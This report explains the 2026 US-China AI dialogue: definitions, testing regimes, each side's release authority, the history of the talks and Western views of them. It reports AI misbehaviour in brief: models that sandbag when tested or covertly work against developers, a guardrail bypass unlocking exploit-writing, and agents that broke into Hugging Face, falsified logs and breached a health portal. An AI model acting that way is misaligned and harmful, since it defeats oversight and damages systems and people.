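# Official dialogue between rival states on testing and releasing AI models

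## Terms, institutions and who decides on release

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, agreed in September 2026 to hold official talks about the technology. By 10 November, they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that day that he also expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

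Washington calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that on 29 September President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The two terms therefore mean the same thing in American documents from that autumn.

Bessent's phrase could cover very different activities. Officials might compare how they design tests, share results, let the other side's testers examine a model, or agree that certain models must pass a test before anyone outside the company can use them. "Best practices" suggests the first, which is the least demanding. Even that presupposes that both sides mean roughly the same thing by an advanced model, a test and a release, and that a government has some say over the release.

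### Models, releases and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, which complicates drafting an agreement, and American lawmakers and officials have tried two ways of setting a fixed definition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That threshold is public, but it measures the computation used in training, which indicates only indirectly what a model can do. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency,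 designate "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. The benchmarks are classified, so a foreign government cannot see what the threshold is.

Release means making a model available outside its developer, and the degree of access varies. Under limited access, only selected users get the model. In late June 2026, for example, Anthropic, a leading US developer, offered its Mythos 5 model to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A public service, such as a chatbot, is open to any customer, but the model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can switch it off. An open-weight release puts the trained parameters (the weights) online for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

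The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models fairly easily. It places the best of these models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the skill. If a bad test result arrives a week after launch, a company can still withdraw a public service, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

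Testers run evaluations, the structured tests Bessent was talking about, to learn three things. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A propensity evaluation looks at what it tends to do when it has the choice. Apollo Research, one of four outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A safeguards evaluation checks whether measures such as refusals, access restrictions and the classifiers that screen questions and answers prevent misuse.

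DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The same questions measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person already knows, and show where safeguards are missing. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models were right about 67% of the time, and that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

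Any capability score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task from a bare prompt may manage it with a search tool and twenty attempts, so a low score after weak elicitation proves little. Bengio and colleagues want testers to go as far as retraining an open-weight model to cause harm before its release, because attackers will be able to do so afterwards. They also warn that a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Two governments that exchanged scores would learn very little from each other unless they also explained their elicitation methods.

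A test can reveal a limit or a vulnerability, and the difference matters between rivals. A limit is something a model cannot do, or cannot do reliably. For example, a model that gets a third of the DualChem questions wrong is an unreliable guide to that kind of chemistry. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a model, or a system built on it, behave as its operator did not intend. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, researchers found a way around the guardrails on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which gave them access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. A rival can use news of a limit to judge how far a developer has got, but it can exploit the details of a vulnerability until the developer repairs it.

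### Who decides in the United States

Under American law, the developer decides whether to release a model. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI statute by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states regulating AI on their own. Large developers work under safety frameworks that they write themselves, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they take once a model has them.

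Some US states have made this practice a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese and US rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to an October 2026 report by WXXI News. As these sources describe them, neither law makes developers wait for a permit before releasing a model. States can also go to court afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a "loss of control" over its models.

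Federal testing before release is voluntary for developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models by agreement with their developers. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly everything written before the autumn of 2026 uses the older name. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a separate process for models with advanced cyber skills, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. These agencies must consult NIST, which has no other role in the process.

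Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to other "trusted partners". The order sets no waiting period before a public launch. It also provides that none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would directly affect what Bessent can offer China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director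 both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside checks the result. A classified benchmark is also poorly suited to an exchange with a rival. The methods behind CAISI's less secret work would be easier to share.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a different method, a licence requirement, to stop a release. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain partners for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the directive (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

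The legal basis was weak. Commerce relied on a 2018 export-control statute and a rule about foreign military intelligence, but as Mayer Brown points out, three of the department's own advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over such remote use, which suggests its sponsors did not think the department already had it.

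OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, without any letter. It previewed the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to such a system. That think tank is a firm critic of the president, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, had reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. An article in Just Security counters that the president cannot create a permit requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

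The two positions are compatible. An American negotiator can truthfully say that release is the developer's decision, since no law requires a company to ask permission. A Chinese negotiator can reply, with some evidence, that Washington can stop a release when it wants to, since both developers that the government pressured in June gave way. A company that fought might win in court, but its model would sit idle in the meantime.

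These arrangements may not last. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors has also proposed a rewrite that would leave stricter state laws in force.

### Who decides in China

In China, the state decides on release, at least for services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued Interim Measures for generative AI services in 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register its model with the CAC and pass a security assessment before launch. These requirements were still the core of the system when Zhang and colleagues published their survey in June 2026.

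The assessment requires a provider to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 categories of risk along these lines. They are mostly different from the risks that worry American security agencies. Zhang and colleagues judge that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they urge regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well. The CAC can refuse a launch, but its approval is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

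The rules cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a company that only uses a model in-house. It is less clear how well they fit open-weight releases, which many Chinese developers publish.

China relies largely on company promises to manage the most serious risks, much as the United States does. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before releasing them, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results.

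### Who could do the talking

An exchange about testing needs people who know how to test models and people who can make commitments for their government, and the two groups seldom work in the same office.

| Body | Role | Legal power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Develops tests and evaluates models | None; developers take part by choice |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Does similar work inside the British science ministry | None; developers take part by choice |
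| US Treasury | Co-leads the framework for covered frontier models; Bessent speaks for the dialogue | None under the order |
| White House | Directs the federal agencies | Can set agencies to work, but needs a statute for a licensing duty |
| US Commerce Department | Runs export controls | Restricted two models in June 2026, on disputed grounds |
| China's foreign ministry | Conducts diplomacy | None |
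| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registers and assesses public AI services | Can refuse a launch |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links Chinese research institutes and presents itself abroad as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes | None |

CAISI and the Chinese association are the obvious bodies to discuss testing methods, but neither could bind anyone. The Treasury and the foreign ministry could agree on a text, but they would need technical expertise from elsewhere. Of these bodies, only the CAC has a settled legal power to stop a launch, and its remit is domestic. The British institute is not part of talks between Washington and Beijing, but its joint testing of models with its American counterpart gives some idea of how far such cooperation can go between allies.

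Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. In Track 1, or official dialogue, governments talk to governments, as in the talks Bessent described. Track 2 brings together private experts, such as academics and company researchers, who can speak more freely because they commit nobody. Track 1.5 mixes officials with experts. The May 2026 meeting in Singapore that led to the *Singapore Consensus* came close to Track 1.5. The contributors listed by Bengio and colleagues include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, of a research academy with ties to the Chinese government, and of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. No contributor gives CAISI as an affiliation.

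## Official talks from 2023 to December 2026

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials had held one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Their other bilateral agreements on AI amounted to a sentence or two in the record of a presidential summit.

### Bletchley to Lima, 2023 and 2024

Britain brought the US and Chinese governments to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening. Both governments signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, as did 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm, whether intended or not, and promised to cooperate on the risks.

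In a smaller meeting on the second day, the United States, Britain and several allies agreed with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that governments should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of that arrangement.

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. In its published summary of the meeting, the White House said they had affirmed the need to make AI safer through talks between their governments. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television review, traces the dialogue between the two governments to that summit.

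The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The foreign ministry's department for North American and Oceanian affairs led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took part in supporting roles. The CAC was the only regulator on either side with an established power to stop a model's launch.

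On Geopolitechs' reading, Beijing saw the session partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for global rules. Each side published its own account, but they issued no joint text and held no second session. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the session's results modest.

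At their last summit, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one specific rule, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this rule. They also recorded that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that is too general to judge either country's conduct by.

The sentence on nuclear weapons required little new from Washington, since the United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for such decisions. It also included no way to verify compliance. But it specifies a decision and who must make it, and both governments put it in writing. Before the new dialogue began, Asia Society called it "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date".

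### The experts' talks

Private experts met more often than officials in these years and said more about testing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Western and Chinese scientists, began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The conveners included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

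At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare together for emergencies and to make developers show that their models were safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for safety assessments before deployment and for red lines that outsiders could verify.

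No government signed these statements, but they show that Chinese and Western scientists could agree on a list of dangers to test for. That list matches the concerns of American security agencies much more closely than the 31 categories in China's national standard do.

Other expert talks were held privately or covered a different subject. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice during 2023. The National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organization, has published a consensus text from an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy (NCUSCR 2026). The text compares the two governments' industrial policies, such as the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and China's guidance documents for its technology sectors.

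### The gap in 2025

The official dialogue lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Geneva channel and the State Department's envoy post both ended with the change of administration, according to Asia Society. In February, China signed the closing declaration at the AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused.

Xi tried to revive the subject when he met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025. He listed AI among the fields in which the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease (Fortune, 2025; The Diplomat, *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’*, 2025). The Diplomat could not establish how the White House had responded. The meeting was mostly about tariffs, fentanyl, soybeans and rare earths.

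By September 2026, the gap since Geneva had lasted more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, called this remarkable given how fast the technology had moved and how many incidents there had been.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A week earlier, as Fudan University noted in a preview of the trip, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue with Bessent in charge. In Geneva, by contrast, national security and diplomatic staff had led for the United States.

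The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". It also lists a visit by Xi to Washington in the autumn and a promise by each country to support the other as host of a summit that year, China for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and the United States for the G20 group of large economies. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed in answer to a question at his daily briefing that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or delegation.

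Dawat Media's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* reports that Bessent expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from hackers and criminal groups. Such an agreement would concern access to models, especially through open-weight releases and stolen weights. It would involve testing only to decide which models need protecting.

Chinese scholars soon suggested agendas of their own. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua researcher who thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and wanted narrow work on risks both countries clearly shared. Her examples were technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint AI crisis exercises, a common vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and Bessent raised exchanges on evaluation in November. Neither government had mentioned the exercises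 or the vocabulary in its statements on the dialogue.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Officials next took up AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, at the end of a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, which records only that a discussion took place.

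Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent, on the American side, concentrated on setting up the incident channel that weekend. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) relays his account of two risks under discussion, AI agents acting outside anyone's control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. These were a sensible place to start because neither government wants them and neither has to blame the other for them.

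Holding the AI talks alongside trade talks meant that Bessent and He, who already met regularly and had access to their presidents, could get a short text approved within days. No public account of the New York talks mentions a technical expert.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At the White House on 24 September, he said that as competitors in AI, the two countries had all the more reason to cooperate and should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that he also called for joint work against misuse and for human control of the technology. According to a later Straits Times article, Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

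Each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
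| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel "for SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a channel "for AI incidents" |
| Testing and release | No mention | No mention |

The passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated them together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests both governments count the New York talks as an earlier one. The American wording would have allowed a meeting in October.

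The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. American agencies now treat the terms as synonyms, so the difference need not cause problems. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which do not yet exist. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident with an ordinary chatbot could exploit this ambiguity, which a shared definition would have removed.

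Exchanging views on risks and benefits could include discussing testing, but does not require it. The texts are just as vague about the incident channel. Arab48 notes that the White House did not say which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident it would be used for.

Assessments of the September result varied. CCTV News called the channel an important breakthrough because it turned the May understanding into a regular mechanism. CBS News saw no major breakthroughs at the summit, though it noted that the two governments had also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel* from VOA, the US government's international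 broadcaster.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, eight days before the APEC summit in Shenzhen. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also made his remark about testing models before release in this speech, and said in the same sentence that he expected the two sides to exchange practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

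This speech is the main public evidence that testing is on the agenda. Bessent was describing what he expected, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it. His statement is still useful evidence to some degree, because he leads the American side of the talks and was reading from prepared remarks.

Bessent also said that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was already running. Bessent's account is safer to rely on because he was closer to the negotiations and spoke a month later. Officials may have been using an informal version in the meantime.

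On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, for the third time that year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the meeting lasted an hour. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and the conversation continued into an unplanned lunch.

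China published a readout promptly, but the White House had still not released one the next day, when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The American account therefore comes from interviews. Trump spoke to NBC on 19 November, as reported by 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Bessent spoke to CNBC on 20 November, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes the sentence on AI from the official Chinese account.

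| Account | Content on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout, 19 November | Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control | Written |
| Trump, 19 November | He and Xi agreed that some limits, at least minimal ones, would be a good thing | Interview |
| Bessent, 20 November | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Interview |

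The Chinese readout, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one item that both presidents agreed on, a plan of action for "strategic stability" between the two countries. The sentence on AI records something Xi said to Trump, but it does not give Trump's reply or single out military uses.

Trump's account gives few details. When NBC asked what the minimum would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed international rules. In his APEC remarks he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said of the technology that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. He could hold both views if he meant limits that each country sets for itself, but nothing he said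 confirms or rules that out.

Bessent's claim is the most important of the three, and he worded it in two ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is broader and would cover a drone choosing a target or a program sorting intelligence reports. The second would cover the start of a war or a large strike, but not most military uses of AI.

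Being involved is also a weaker requirement than the human control that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on such recommendations. CCTV News, citing a CNN report, describes a case from September in which humans were involved throughout but nearly acted on a chatbot's error. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and US forces prepared to board the ship. An officer found the error at the last moment.

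VOA reports that the written statements released after the talks do not mention the military understanding. As of late November, neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent attended the meeting, so he probably did not invent the exchange, but he was listing the achievements of his president's trip when he described it. The Diplomat had observed a year earlier that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed because the two sides "couldn't agree on what they had agreed upon". An oral understanding that only one side has described could collapse for the same reason. Until Beijing confirms it, the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima remains the firmest commitment on military AI that the two countries share.

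It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate working session, since no known report describes one. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said in advance that the summit would move the dialogue forward. If so, the presidents and their senior ministers had about an hour, plus lunch, to cover AI, trade, Taiwan and Iran, which is not enough time to compare test methods.

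### Miami and Manchester

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has announced an AI session or a date for the next round of the dialogue.

In Miami, Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for a year. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to unite the wealthy countries around common AI standards, in what he calls a pact. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, reports that he presented four principles to members of parliament: humans should control AI, laboratories should be open about new discoveries, independent bodies should verify how developers manage risk, and countries should make the most of the technology's benefits.

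Independent verification, in which someone other than the developer checks the tests, is the principle closest to the subject of the US-China dialogue. American law does not require such a check before a release. British officials intend to raise the principles privately in Miami, where they expect the war in Ukraine to dominate and no separate session on technology to be held. The first aim is agreement on technical standards, which AI companies could largely oversee themselves. Some in the British government think a formal global agreement on regulation would come later and be much harder to reach, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

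The plan is at an early stage. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a great deal of work, and one of Burnham's Labour MPs complained that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expects little more than a speech in Miami, with detailed talks in 2027. National negotiators usually settle the outline of a summit agreement in their first meetings, in December or January and again in March. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, but Burnham has told parliament that would be too late to agree on AI safeguards.

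## Three Western views of what the talks are for

The only purpose the two governments have put in writing for the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Western officials, scholars and AI companies disagree about where that exchange should lead. Some want the two countries to share testing practice and warnings but otherwise go on competing. Sceptics expect little from the talks and worry that the United States will give up part of its lead for them. Others, many of them employees of AI companies, value talks on testing mainly because these could lead to limits on how fast AI develops.

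### A narrow exchange

Scott Bessent argued for a narrow exchange on 16 September, four days before he met He Lifeng in New York. He said in a statement that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks and "bifurcation of our two systems". His offer would not require either country to stop racing. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. They also note that the administration had flatly rejected calls from the industry to slow down.

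The argument for this kind of exchange is that when a model causes an accident, or a terrorist group misuses one, the victims may live far from the country that built it. Each government can supervise only its own developers, so the safety of Americans depends partly on how well Chinese companies test their models, and vice versa. An American testing method might help a Chinese laboratory discover, before release, that its model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. That would make Americans safer too, without making the Chinese model more capable.

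Events in the summer of 2026 support the first step of this argument. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia, a US ally, later said that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

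Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September how his team had fought off the attack. The team first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open model from China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) presents this as an argument for open models. The episode also shows how far the two countries' AI industries already depend on each other's products, including in an emergency.

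The case for sharing precautions against terrorism rests largely on the risks of open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues call managing the misuse of these models a shared international interest, and report that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biochemical misuse. A group planning an attack in either the United States or China could download a model made in the other country. Neither government would gain anything if its companies' models were used in such an attack.

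Bengio and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn, except sensitive intellectual property, serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". At least four of the fourteen members of their steering committee work at Chinese institutions, so this view has supporters on both sides of the Pacific.

Aviation is a useful comparison for accidents. Aircraft makers compete for orders but share safety information, since a crash can put passengers off flying altogether. The comparison works less well for vulnerabilities, because a state could use a fault in a rival's model to attack the systems that run on it, whereas an aircraft maker cannot use a design fault to break into a competitor's factory.

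Supporters therefore try to choose subjects that reveal little about the competition. Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, expects the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start with a more modest aim. He told VOA that the realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

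People who want limits on development object that this plan doesn't address the competitive pressure behind many accidents. A company that cuts its testing short because a competitor is a few weeks behind won't have more time to run tests just because it has a better test manual. Bengio and colleagues lend some support to this objection. They say existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that developers often didn't lack the necessary knowledge, and they conclude that developers also need stronger incentives and more accountability.

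Supporters can answer that each government could provide those incentives at home once it has tests it trusts. That answer is more convincing for China, where the regulator can refuse a launch, than for the United States, where federal testing is voluntary.

### Little to gain and a lead to lose

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, mainly doubts that the talks can produce much. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation hard for both. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worries more about what the United States might give up. Two weeks before the September summit, Harding (2026) argued in *Xi Comes to Washington* that observers should judge the summit by what China did about its existing promises. He preferred no agreement to one that gave up a lasting advantage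 for a temporary diplomatic gain.

Harding does not oppose talking about AI. He expected the presidents to have a chance to discuss guardrails and safety standards, and he wanted American officials to stay sceptical of any guardrail they could not enforce or verify. The sceptics' case has three premises, which need to be examined separately because some have stronger evidence than others.

They assume that the American lead is large enough to matter. Harding describes the United States as well ahead in hardware and software, but he quotes analysts who give it only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese industry that no longer lacks computing power. Estimates of the lead in models are shorter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest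 Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

A lead that short is easy to lose, so American officials have reason to be careful about what they share. But a short lead also limits what secrecy can achieve. If Chinese developers will have similar models within a year anyway, Americans will soon face the risk of accidents with those models in China, whether or not Washington has helped to prevent them.

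The sceptics also expect Beijing to use the talks to seek relief from export controls on chips. This is the best supported of their premises. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington in September, according to Roytburg, and Chinese officials had also brought up American restrictions in Geneva. Holding the AI talks alongside trade talks makes it easier for officials to exchange a concession on one subject for something on another. Harding wants Washington to reject any deal that weakens controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them. The dialogue did not prevent the new chip controls in November.

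Their remaining premise is that commitments would bind only the United States, because it is an open society where journalists, courts, Congress and a company's own employees can all expose a broken promise. A violation in China would be easier to hide. Harding finds reasons for distrust in other areas of the relationship. He wrote in September that China's promised soybean purchases had only recently picked up, and that an agreed sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, also mentions that the American delegation to Beijing in May had orders to throw away anything it received or bought there, probably for fear of espionage. The same fear would make officials hesitate to run Chinese test software on their computers.

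This premise is weaker for promises about release than it first appears. The Chinese government has firmer legal control over public launches than the US government does, so a Chinese promise to hold back a dangerous chatbot might bind Chinese companies more firmly than an American promise would bind OpenAI. The sceptics have a good point about secret work in state laboratories. But exchanging testing methods involves no promise about future behaviour, so their worry about broken commitments is mainly a reason to avoid more ambitious agreements.

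President Trump opposes global rules on AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Roytburg contrasts these statements with Bessent's work on the incident channel and concludes that the administration's public position did not fully match its private diplomacy.

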